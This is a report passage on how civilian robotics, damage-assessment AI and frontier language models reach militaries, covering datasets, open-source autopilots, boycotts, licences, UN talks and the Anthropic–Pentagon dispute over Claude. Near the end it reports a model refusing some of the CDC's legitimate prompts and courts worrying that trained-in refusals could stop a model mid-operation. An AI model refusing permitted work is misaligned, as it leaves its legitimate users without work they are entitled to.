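Kitware won a contract of just under $1 million in response. The official record, *Artificial Intelligence Multimodal Damage Assessment (AI-MDA)*, lists Melamed as the lead researcher and describes plans to extend a design from the Air Force's battle damage program, mainly to radar images. The contract, which runs until September 2027, shows that the military work continued, but the record does not specify whether the design includes anything from the xView2 program that Melamed's team had rebuilt. Both contracts are for research, and neither is evidence that a unit has used the software in a war.

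Other companies have made similar moves. CrowdAI, which built the tool for labeling xBD, later won an Air Force award to supply US Southern Command with software for disaster response and countering smuggling. In a 2021 proposal, summarized by Inknowvation, Athenium Analytics offered to adapt its commercial software, which assesses damaged facilities, so that it could assess battle damage. The company said the technology could also help the Air Force choose weapons. The Air Force paid for the work, but the proposal is weak evidence of what the company delivered.

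The military also continues to support openly published disaster research. Two Air Force researchers contributed to *Image Prior and Posterior Conditional Probability Representation for Efficient Damage Assessment* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for disaster relief. The Air Force's AI accelerator helped fund the work on the BRIGHT Challenge, whose training images include damage from armed conflict. A program trained on such images can learn to assess both disaster damage and battle damage from the start, so it doesn't need to be adapted from one to the other later.

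### What disaster data lacks for war

A wildfire or tsunami usually damages whole neighborhoods, whereas a missile may destroy one building and leave the rest of the street standing. Melamed and colleagues tested whether the winning xView2 programs could detect such isolated damage. They took images of Palu, an Indonesian city hit by an earthquake and tsunami in 2018, and digitally inserted one damaged building into an otherwise intact scene. The programs' F1 scores for destroyed buildings were fairly high on the original images but dropped to between 0.07 and 0.11 on the altered ones, because the programs had learned to judge a building largely by its surroundings.

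In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on real buildings and found the same weakness. Every model missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones. The team also moved unaltered images of intact buildings into damaged neighborhoods. Outside flood zones, the models then classified 73–87% of these buildings as damaged.

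Overall scores hide this because isolated damage is rare in xBD. Only 704 of the 53,850 buildings in the test images are damaged buildings with mostly intact neighbors. A program that missed half of them would lose

352 ÷ 53,850 ≈ 0.7%

of its overall accuracy. In a campaign of precise strikes, such buildings might be most of what an analyst wants to find.

To address this, Kitware trained the fourth-place program on the artificial images. In a test on 45 real isolated buildings with serious damage and 45 undamaged ones, its F1 score rose from zero to 0.51 for major damage and from zero to 0.19 for destruction. Melamed and colleagues took this as a sign that the artificial images were realistic enough. But Guo and colleagues, who had far more real buildings to test, found that a model retrained in this way detected 88% of the artificially inserted buildings and did no better on real ones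 that differed from their neighbors, apparently because it had learned to recognize the editing. Guo's team instead added two small programs to each existing model. One receives only the building's own pixels, and the other trains on buildings whose surroundings have been swapped, so that it learns not to rely on them. This raised the models' detection rate on the artificial cases from 1–6% to 13–39%, which is still too low for an army to depend on.

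xBD's damage grades also fit war poorly. They class a building surrounded by water as having major damage even if its walls are sound. A shell that enters through a window may gut a building but leave its roof intact, so a satellite image from overhead would show almost no damage. Armies also want to know whether a target still works. A command post may be operating with half its roof gone, and an undamaged radar station may be useless because it has lost its power supply. xBD doesn't record whether buildings still function, and it doesn't grade vehicles, runways or bridges.

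In war, an enemy can also paint false damage on a roof or hide real damage under a tarpaulin. Most disasters strike once, but a city at war may suffer new damage every week, so the "before" image soon goes out of date.

As with search drones, a mistake can do more harm in war than in disaster response. If battle damage software misses the damage to a target, a commander may order a second strike on a place where rescuers are at work. Bondar and Mande's argument that image-interpreting software can form part of a weapon system is strongest when such a result leads directly to another attack. A person who reviews each result can prevent some of these mistakes, but only if the software gives its wrong results low confidence scores or the reviewer has time to check the high-confidence results as well.

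### Syria, Ukraine and Gaza

Researchers who map war damage have had to find other data. Knight says that records of destroyed buildings in conflict zones usually come from eyewitnesses or from people examining images by hand, so they are scarce, incomplete and possibly biased. In the most promising study in Knight's report, from 2021, researchers trained a neural network on images of Syrian cities to recognize rubble and bomb craters. A second program then compared the results for nearby places and for earlier and later dates.

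Repeated images help because destruction is rare on any given day and destroyed buildings usually stay destroyed. Suppose 100 of a city's 10,000 buildings are in ruins, and the software detects 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the intact ones. It will flag 90 ruins and 495 intact buildings, so only

90 ÷ 585 ≈ 15%

of its alarms will be right. If an analyst accepts an alarm only when two images taken on different dates both produce it, and the errors are independent, about 81 ruins and 25 intact buildings remain, and 76% of the alarms are right. Real errors are not independent, since an odd-looking roof may fool the software twice, so the actual gain is smaller. The Syrian study reached an average precision of just over 0.42 across six cities. That was useful for tracing how destruction spread, but not good enough to establish what had happened to a particular house.

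Researchers mapping damage in Ukraine and Gaza have relied heavily on free radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (2024) presents a method that covers the whole Gaza Strip and can update its maps with each new image. Researchers can combine the maps with prewar population data to estimate how many people the destruction has displaced. In 2025 Dietrich and other researchers in Zurich published an open tool for mapping destruction across Ukraine from the same kind of images. Dietrich later worked on Sentinel images of natural disasters, so in this case the research moved from war to disaster relief.

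These maps serve journalists, courts and aid agencies as well as scholars. *'The violence leaves a mark'* (Pultarova, 2026) describes how satellites make it harder for regimes to hide their crimes. UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite center, assesses damage from both wars and disasters, and Knight lists it among the users of xView2's programs. A civilian organization could therefore use DIU's disaster software to assess war damage for humanitarian reasons, without involving an army.

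The military has noticed this work. In its 2025 request for damage assessment software, the NGA cites a BBC report that at least half of Gaza's buildings were damaged or destroyed, and a public health study of damage to the territory's infrastructure. Both were meant to document the harm done by another military's bombardment. The NGA cites them as examples of how analysts use satellite images, and does not ask companies to adopt the researchers' methods.

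### Volunteer maps

Damage assessment software needs a record of where buildings stood before the damage. Volunteers have already mapped many of them in OpenStreetMap, a free world map that anyone can edit. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which grew out of the response to the 2010 Haiti earthquake, organizes volunteers to trace roads and buildings from satellite images for aid workers, often in places that commercial maps cover badly. Cioppa and colleagues describe a system that grades pixels for damage, then uses OpenStreetMap's outlines to give each building a single grade. With the outlines, the software doesn't have to find the buildings itself, which is one of its weakest steps.

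The NGA "strongly encouraged" companies answering its 2025 request to use commercial or open building outlines, and required a good reason from any that did not. The request does not name OpenStreetMap, but it is an obvious candidate. *Simulation Support for Building Damage Assessment* describes how engineers at the Rochester Institute of Technology used OpenStreetMap's roads and outlines to build simulated damage scenes for training AI, in areas that a contract sponsor chose. Neither case shows that soldiers have used volunteers' maps in an operation, although, as with free software, they could do so without leaving a record.

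The license gives humanitarian mappers no way to exclude armies, so their main protection is to leave things off the map. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian contributors asked others to stop editing the map of their country, for fear of helping the invaders. But leaving things off also keeps information from aid workers, who need to know about a new road or shelter as much as an enemy does. It also does little about existing data, since anyone with a copy of the map still has the outlines that volunteers traced years earlier.

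### What xView2 saved the military

Even without xView2, the Pentagon would very probably have paid for research on automated battle damage assessment. It already had analysts doing the job by hand, far more satellite images than they could examine, and programs that applied AI to drone video. According to Federal Compass' *Artificial Intelligence Battle Damage Assessment*, two bidders competed for the Air Force's 2021 contract. The Syrian study shows that researchers could also train a network directly on war damage.

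xBD's main contribution was to spare Kitware the work of labeling hundreds of thousands of buildings before it could run an experiment. That may have saved a year or so, and the winning programs gave the company something to test. But what Kitware learned from them was largely that they failed on isolated damage. Its 2025 project depends less on large labeled datasets like xBD, because it starts from a general model pretrained on satellite images and needs only a few labeled examples of damage. The contest's effect on military research was therefore real but probably modest, and there is no good evidence that it has yet changed how any armed force assesses damage in combat.

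## Obstacles to transfer and attempts to prevent it

Kitware got xView2's data and winning programs for free but found the programs poorly suited to war. Maaike Verbruggen, who co-wrote SIPRI's 2017 survey of autonomous weapons, argued in 2019 that armed forces have this kind of trouble with civilian technology more often than people assume. She thought it was too simple to say that civilian robotics and AI are making autonomous weapons easy to build, a common claim that some people treat as a reason to ban such weapons quickly and others as a reason a ban could never work.

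### Why armies struggle with civilian technology

Some obstacles arise before any engineering begins. According to Utrecht University's summary of Verbruggen's paper, many companies find that governments spend too little to justify learning how to sell to them. Managers may want defense work that their staff refuse to do, as happened at Google over the Pentagon's Project Maven. Civilian and defense firms also work differently, and their people seldom know one another. Army scientists got around the lack of contacts by seeking out Overland AI's Byron Boots themselves, but the first production contract still took eight years.

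Adapting the technology is also difficult. Verbruggen writes that nobody can take a finished program, "change the names of a few variables and add a machine gun to it". If a program learns from examples, people have to collect and label them. War has few fixed routines, so examples from one battle may be a poor guide to the next.

The obstacles vary by country. In Israel, which has conscription, about 90% of technology workers are veterans, so they already understand what soldiers need. In China, public and private organizations are not clearly separated. Most research on the subject concerns the United States, so its findings about "the military" may apply only to the Pentagon.

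In the 2016 SIPRI study of where autonomy research happens, Boulanin agrees that civilian industry leads. A specialized arms maker has one main customer, the state, and rarely develops a product until the state has promised to pay. Five of the largest American defense contractors together spent about $4 billion a year on research and development, less than half of what either Microsoft or Toyota spent. The Pentagon put its own spending on autonomy research at $149 million for fiscal 2015. Toyota committed a third of that sum to research centers at two universities, Stanford and MIT. Robot builders also benefited from products not designed for robots, including smartphone sensors and the Kinect, a cheap 3D scanner that Microsoft made for video games.

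But civilian companies lead partly because they have chosen easier problems, in places they can map in advance and where no enemy interferes. Boulanin concludes that armed forces can rarely use commercial autonomous systems without substantial changes, and that they still need defense companies to make those changes. He also found that large drones could already have flown whole missions by themselves, but many in the military wanted people to keep flying aircraft rather than supervise them.

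### Why Ukraine adapted faster

The war in Ukraine looks like a counterexample, because Ukrainian soldiers quickly turned large numbers of commercial drones into weapons. Righetti and Boulanin think this happened mainly because such drones had become cheap, and that 3D printing and open-source software also made them easier to build and modify.

The difference was largely due to what the Ukrainians were adapting. Verbruggen was writing about weapons that choose their own targets, while pilots fly most of Ukraine's small attack drones. Fixing a grenade to a racing drone is close to adding a machine gun to an existing program. It worked because the pilot made the judgments that software would otherwise have had to make, so nobody first had to label thousands of images of tanks to train that software.

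Low prices also made failures tolerable. If a drone costs c and hits its target with probability p, the average cost of a hit is

c ÷ p.

Suppose a $500 drone hits its target once in five flights, and a $50,000 missile hits nine times in ten. Each hit costs $2,500 with the drone and about $55,600 with the missile. An army that can afford to lose four drones out of five does not need to rebuild them to military standards. This comparison excludes the harm caused when a weapon that selects its own targets fails, and some of those failures would be attacks on the wrong people.

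The war also removed organizational obstacles. Soldiers made some of the modifications themselves, so they did not have to explain their needs to a distant company, and the invasion presumably made many engineers more willing to help.

More demanding machines, such as Foundation's humanoids, still had problems in Ukraine. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, SIPRI researcher Alexander Blanchard calls autonomous weapons "a battlefield reality" in the war, but CSIS found that AI there rarely carries out a whole attack by itself. Verbruggen's argument therefore still holds fairly well for machines that choose targets, but it applies poorly to cheap machines that people fly.

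### SCHAFT and DARPA's money

Some civilians have tried to prevent transfer by refusing military money. The roboticists Junichi Urata and Yuto Nakanishi wanted to enter DARPA's rescue robot contest, but the University of Tokyo, where they worked, did not allow its researchers to accept funds from a military agency. IEEE Spectrum reports that they left their posts and founded SCHAFT. They brought to the contest what they had learned in about a decade of work on humanoids at the university. There they had developed powerful liquid-cooled motors and software that kept a pair of robot legs upright when Urata kicked them.

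Google bought SCHAFT in 2013, a few months before the team won the DARPA Robotics Challenge trials. The win made SCHAFT eligible for $1 million from DARPA to prepare for the final. SCHAFT turned the money down and said it would fund itself, according to IEEE Spectrum's *SCHAFT Staying in DARPA Robotics Challenge, More Teams Joining DRC Finals*. Observers guessed that Google wanted no financial ties to the US military, but Google would not discuss its reasons.

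DARPA split the million dollars SCHAFT had declined between two other teams, one of which then divided in two, so the money supported three teams instead of one. Gill Pratt said in Live Science's *Google-Owned Company Rejects Military Funds for Robotics Contest* that SCHAFT's decision allowed DARPA to expand the competition. KAIST, which had tied with those two teams in the trials, also joined the final at its own expense and won. It could probably have entered anyway, because DARPA was still accepting self-funded teams.

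SCHAFT later withdrew altogether to work on what DARPA described as its first commercial product. Google eventually dissolved the company, Nakanishi recalled on joining the space robotics company GITAI. The robot that won the trials seems never to have become a product for an army or anyone else, probably more because of Google's business decisions than the refusal of DARPA's money.

### The boycott of KAIST

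In February 2018 KAIST opened a research center for defense and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems, one of two South Korean makers of cluster munitions. According to The Japan Times (2018), the center planned to work on command systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, aircraft training, and software to recognize and track objects. Korean media also reported plans for armed quadcopters.

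On April 4 more than 50 researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST. They would not visit the university, host its staff or join its research until it promised not to develop AI weapons without "meaningful human control". The Engineer quoted KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, as replying that it had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". Toby Walsh, the AI professor who organized the boycott, had been asking about the center since early March. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, he said the reply left some questions unanswered and that he had heard of four autonomous weapons projects there. The signatories still accepted KAIST's assurances, and the boycott ended on April 9, according to Conn (2018), *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*.

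KAIST made a public commitment after academics threatened a boycott, which a month of private questions had not achieved. Foreign academics had leverage over KAIST that they would not have had over Hanwha, because a university depends on visitors and joint research. But KAIST could keep the promise and still do everything on the center's announced list, since a navigation or tracking program can be used in a weapon that a person fires. There is no sign that KAIST cancelled any project or agreed to let outsiders check its compliance. The promise also did not cover KAIST's spinoff, Rainbow Robotics. Even if it had, it would have allowed the remotely controlled weapon planned for Rainbow's army robot, because a human operates it.

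### Promises not to arm robots

In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Unitree and Open Robotics signed an open letter against weaponizing general-purpose robots. In Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), Open Robotics, which maintained ROS at the time, promised not to weaponize mobile robots or support others who did. It said this had been its internal policy from the start, so in its case the letter mainly made an existing policy public.

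Boston Dynamics and the letter's other signatories objected to arming robots, but not to selling them to militaries, so South Korea's army could use Spot for surveillance without the company breaking its pledge. If a customer armed a robot, a manufacturer with suitable terms of sale could refuse software updates, sue, or blacklist the buyer. These penalties would matter to an army that wants to keep its robots running for years, but would do little to deter a group that plans to use a robot once.

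Holybro, which sells autopilot boards and other drone parts, has a stricter rule. Its *Code of Conduct* bars the sale of parts for weapons or for any military drone, ground vehicle or robot, armed or not. The company also refuses all sales to certain embargoed places, including Russia, Belarus and Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. The ban on military use also excludes Ukraine's army. Buyers have to acknowledge the restrictions before they pay, but this mainly stops those who are honest about their plans, and even an honest buyer may resell a part.

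The AI researcher Stuart Russell, writing for the World Economic Forum (2022), proposed that all makers of small civilian drones verify their customers, program in geographical limits and fit hardware switches that can disable the aircraft. Software limits are the weakest of these measures if the owner can replace the software. According to Righetti and Boulanin, groups such as Islamic State have already found ways around no-fly zones. Russell also wanted governments to look for people who accumulate parts in bulk or build assembly lines. That seems more promising, because a hobbyist might order one autopilot board but not several thousand.

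### Why an open license cannot bind a distant user

Developers of free software cannot block military use by refusing to sell it. Since January 2018, ArduPilot's developers have pledged not to knowingly support its use in weapons. Under the ArduPilot (2018) code of conduct, contributors may not modify the software for weapons or knowingly design, test or use an armed system that runs it, even in their own time. Maintainers can reject a contributor's code or ban the person from the project, but they cannot stop someone from downloading the program and using it, as the Security Service of Ukraine could do before Operation Spiderweb.

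In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, an ArduPilot developer acknowledged that people were using the software as a weapon in numerous conflicts and that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise it. The developer added that the team fully supports search-and-rescue equipment, which can be hard to separate from a weaponized version. Another participant had long felt uneasy that ArduPilot helps hobbyists drop bags of flour, because the calculation is the same for a bomb.

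Open Robotics has the same difficulty with ROS. It says its permissive licenses make it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit military use.

The software licenses for ArduPilot and ROS place no conditions on what a robot does. ArduPilot's conditions cover sharing changes to the code, and ROS's licenses require little more than keeping the copyright notices.

If the developers of an open-source autopilot forbade its use in weapons starting with version 5, anyone with version 4 could still use, improve and share that version under its original license. The developers may not be free to change the terms for version 5 either, because in many projects each contributor owns the rights to the code they wrote, so all of them would have to agree. By the usual definition, software that forbids a particular field of use is no longer open source, so some contributors would probably leave and continue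 developing from version 4.

Even if the ban took effect, the developers would have to enforce it. They would need to discover that a drone was running version 5, find out who had installed it, and sue in a court with power over that person. A militia would ignore the summons, and a foreign army could keep its software secret or claim immunity. A court in the army's own country would be unlikely to ground its drones during a war.

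The developers can withhold their labor, and Open Robotics promises not to directly help people who build weapons. That could hinder a small group that cannot fix its own code, but it makes much less difference to the US Army, which has programmers and its own version of ROS.

### The case for supplying armies

Auterion, which Lorenz Meier co-founded to build on PX4, takes the opposite view from Holybro. Its *Code of ethics* promises not to withhold the company's technology from "democratic institutions that protect the freedoms we enjoy". Auterion will work only with elected governments in countries with a free press, and it rejects technologies whose purposes conflict with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

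There is a serious argument for engineers in democracies taking military work. If they refuse, their own governments lose their help, while an authoritarian government may give its engineers no choice. Open code makes the imbalance worse, because Russia can still use a program whose developer refuses to lend Ukraine expertise. Russian forces seem to have been using ArduPilot already. In the ArduPilot thread, one participant defended armed use of the software to protect civilians from terrorist attacks. Engineers who take military work may also be able to make a weapon more reliable, or insist that a person confirm its target, which they can't do from outside.

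Elections, however, do not guarantee that a government will use its weapons lawfully, and voters may replace a careful government with a reckless one after the weapons arrive. Auterion also has a financial interest in its principle, since the Pentagon is a customer. The company contributes improvements to open-source projects, and a government that Auterion would never accept as a customer can download them. Auterion can withhold only its private software, hardware and help.

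The case for supplying an army is strongest when a democracy is defending itself against invasion, as Ukraine is. The case for supplying armies in general is weaker, because the code of ethics sets requirements for the kind of government the customer has but includes much less about how that government will fight.

### Proposals for open robotics

Righetti and Boulanin want to keep most robotics research open but have researchers consider misuse before they publish. They point out that few groups could build a nuclear weapon, while almost any determined person could make a mobile weapon from open designs and commercial parts. Yet nuclear and biological research have strict rules, and robotics has almost none. Preprint servers for biology and medicine screen papers for dangerous material, but roboticists have no equivalent.

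Righetti and Boulanin's plan starts with teaching students about misuse in core robotics courses, which universities could do on their own. Funders, journals and conferences would then reward researchers who assess the risks of their own work. One method is to score the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm from 1 to 3 each, then multiply the two. A program for a surgical robot might score 1 × 2 = 2, and a drone autopilot 3 × 3 = 9. Righetti and Boulanin consider drone flight software the riskier of the two because it is easier to misuse directly and can do harm on a larger scale. Middling scores are harder to classify, since their chart marks a 3 as medium risk but its caption lists it as low, and the caption puts a 6 in both the medium and high bands.

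For the riskiest work, they suggest screening papers and controlling access to code. Users would have to prove who they are and state what they want the code for, as customers of gene synthesis companies already do. Developers could also release a program in stages or publish a less capable version.

Such a gate would probably have applied to ArduPilot. It might not have stopped Andrew Tridgell, who wanted to enter a rescue contest and had nothing to hide, but it could have discouraged some of the volunteers who found and fixed bugs. It also would not affect copies already in circulation. Righetti and Boulanin recognize that companies or governments might use such controls as a pretext for closing off research.

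In 2016 Boulanin advised diplomats to concentrate on the development stage, because policing basic research would be impractical and might harm civilian innovation. Controls on mature software fit that advice, but screening research papers goes beyond it. One of the less controversial proposals, which may also be among the most useful, is for a professional body to record cases in which people use robotics research for military or harmful purposes. Much of the current evidence of such use comes from footage, captured drones and the occasional contract.

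Researchers and companies would also agree on uses they will not support and prohibit them in licenses or terms of use. Such terms could apply across borders, but Righetti and Boulanin concede that they might not stand up well in court. They also expect agreement to be difficult, because governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and remain widely divided.

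### The UN decision of November 2026

Those governments made progress on November 21, 2026, at a review conference in Geneva of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful or indiscriminate arms. Its 128 member states make decisions by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it would be binding.

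The experts will start from a report on three years of work, which they adopted by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations transcript. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the conference did not commit to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Switzerland, which chaired the talks, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate for binding rules.

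A government that joins a treaty can pass laws for every company and person in its territory, which a software license cannot do. But the treaty would cover only part of what armies take from civilian robotics. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Rules based on that definition would apply to an army that added such targeting to a rescue drone, but not to one that used the drone's autopilot and let a pilot choose the target. The experts are due to recommend either a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework, and the United States or Russia could still block a binding protocol under the consensus rule.

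## How frontier AI models have reached militaries

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, mostly keep their models and sell access to them. This gives them more say over who uses their models than ArduPilot's volunteers have over their program, which they gave away and cannot take back. In 2023 OpenAI, Meta and Google still had rules against some or all military work. By 2026 the US Defense Department was using models from most of the leading American labs, and one of them, Anthropic, was suing the department over two uses that the company refused to allow.

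### The companies change their rules

OpenAI started the current AI boom when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 10, 2024, when the company removed that phrase. The new policy still prohibited customers from developing weapons or hurting people. OpenAI said some national security work fit its mission, such as helping DARPA with tools to secure open-source software. In December 2024, it partnered with Anduril, a maker of military drones, to improve defenses against enemy drones.

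Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models (the numbers each model learns in training), so anyone can download and run them. Its terms of use prohibited military applications, but on November 4, 2024, Meta exempted US agencies and their contractors. Meta said that Lockheed Martin, for example, was using Llama to generate code, and that Scale AI was adapting it to help plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses.

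In 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the promise from its AI principles in February 2025. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments on national security.

In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. These figures are ceilings and don't show what the Pentagon actually bought. American defense and intelligence agencies had already been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Agencies were therefore using the product before the Pentagon's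 AI office signed its agreement, whereas soldiers tried prototypes of off-road driving software for years before anyone signed a production contract.

### What the models do

Armed forces use general models for very different jobs, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Use | Furthest stage reached by the US military |
|---|---|
| Office work | Routine use |
| Writing and securing software | Purchase of products made with AI; reported use in cybersecurity |
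| Intelligence analysis | Operational use |
| Planning | Purchase |
| Targeting support | Operational use, according to press reports |
| Control of vehicles | Trial |

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for office work, in December 2025, first with Google's Gemini and later with other companies' models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes one official who refuses to see any document that staff have not run through AI at least once. Another official could do in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the tools around the model. GenAI.mil could not read the official's inbox, and the official could not use it to build agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Other users may have been able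 to build them, since a GenAI.mil team was training Pacific Fleet sailors to do so in July 2026.

Defense contractors sell the government software products that contain Claude or that they made with its help. Nobody has published a count of how much military code AI has written. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon also permitted offensive cyber operations. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a model Anthropic was promoting for defensive cybersecurity, in April 2026.

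The evidence is strongest for intelligence analysis. Project Maven, the drone-video program, has grown into the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir. The platform used Claude to sort and analyze intelligence until the Pentagon replaced the model, as the BBC reported in an article that Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

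The Pentagon hired Scale AI in March 2025 to bring AI agents into campaign planning and war games, initially for its commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. According to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the department began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations." That phrase could equally mean planning or summarizing reports for planners.

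Most of the evidence on targeting comes from unnamed officials. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, with Claude inside it, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The court record supports these reports only in part. In a memo, the Pentagon complained that Anthropic's leaders questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems" during active operations. This confirms that Claude was in such systems, but not what it did there.

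A model that proposes targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. But it is much closer to the decision to kill than anything armed forces took from the rescue contests, and an officer who receives hundreds of ranked suggestions a day may have little time to question each one.

### The dispute over Claude

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection. They had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, while the two sides were discussing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered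 the department to include a similar clause in every contract it uses to buy AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier if it wanted one.

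The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what it may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two bans, but only if the department called the company in real time to ask. An officer in the middle of an attack cannot wait for a vendor to answer, so even someone who shares Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons has reason to take this objection seriously. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stressing the uncertainty commanders face when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

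Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on February 24. They disagreed mainly about who should make the final decision. Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats imply contradictory views of Claude, as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

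On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about new contract language.

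OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban. It accepted "all lawful purposes", but under the contract language it published, the department will not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That limit would shift if the Pentagon changed its policy. OpenAI said it would also run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and not on devices such as drones. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". He had a point about the wording, but keeping a model off the drone is a real obstacle to using it in a weapon that must work without a radio link.

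Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts have reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to exclude a company that would not permit those uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

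On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

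Even a complete victory would not require the Pentagon to use Claude again. Lin noted that the department can choose its suppliers, and it has already chosen others. Michael said on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. The department finished by early October, roughly five weeks after its 180-day deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

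### What a supplier can control

With ordinary hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers and the customer sends it requests. The supplier can screen those requests, watch for forbidden uses and close the account. The supplier can do none of this once a customer has downloaded the weights, because the customer can then run the model independently.

Claude Gov, the version of Claude that the Pentagon used, fell between these two. Anthropic never published its weights, but the model ran on systems where the company could not read the prompts, change the model or turn it off. A monitoring program recorded how risky each prompt seemed, but Anthropic could not see the scores. If an analyst had used Claude to track Americans, the company would probably have learned of it from press reports. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore describes the two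 bans as "a purely contractual limit".

Anthropic still had two kinds of influence. A deployed model does not improve, so the Pentagon would have needed the company for each new version. A supplier can also train a model to decline certain requests. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

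This helps explain why the two courts saw the same product so differently. The appeals court worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no way to shut Claude down. She was right that Anthropic had no remote switch, but a model's training could still cause it to refuse a request at a bad moment. The department and its cloud providers test every version before approving it. Those tests should catch the most obvious refusals, but they might miss one that only an unusual battlefield request would trigger.

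Suppliers have much less control over models that can be downloaded. On November 1, 2024, three days before Meta changed its terms for American agencies, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot from an early version of Llama. They adapted it with about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for the field. Meta said that the researchers had broken its rules and that the model was outdated, but it could not take the model away from them. Righetti and Boulanin mention reports of Llama in both the American and the Chinese armed forces.

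That chatbot was a research project. China's military has since turned to Chinese open-weight models, especially DeepSeek's. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a license that places no limits on use. In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek. It also described an armored vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that supposedly used DeepSeek's technology to drive itself at up to 50 kilometers an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours, but speed is not evidence that the assessments were good.

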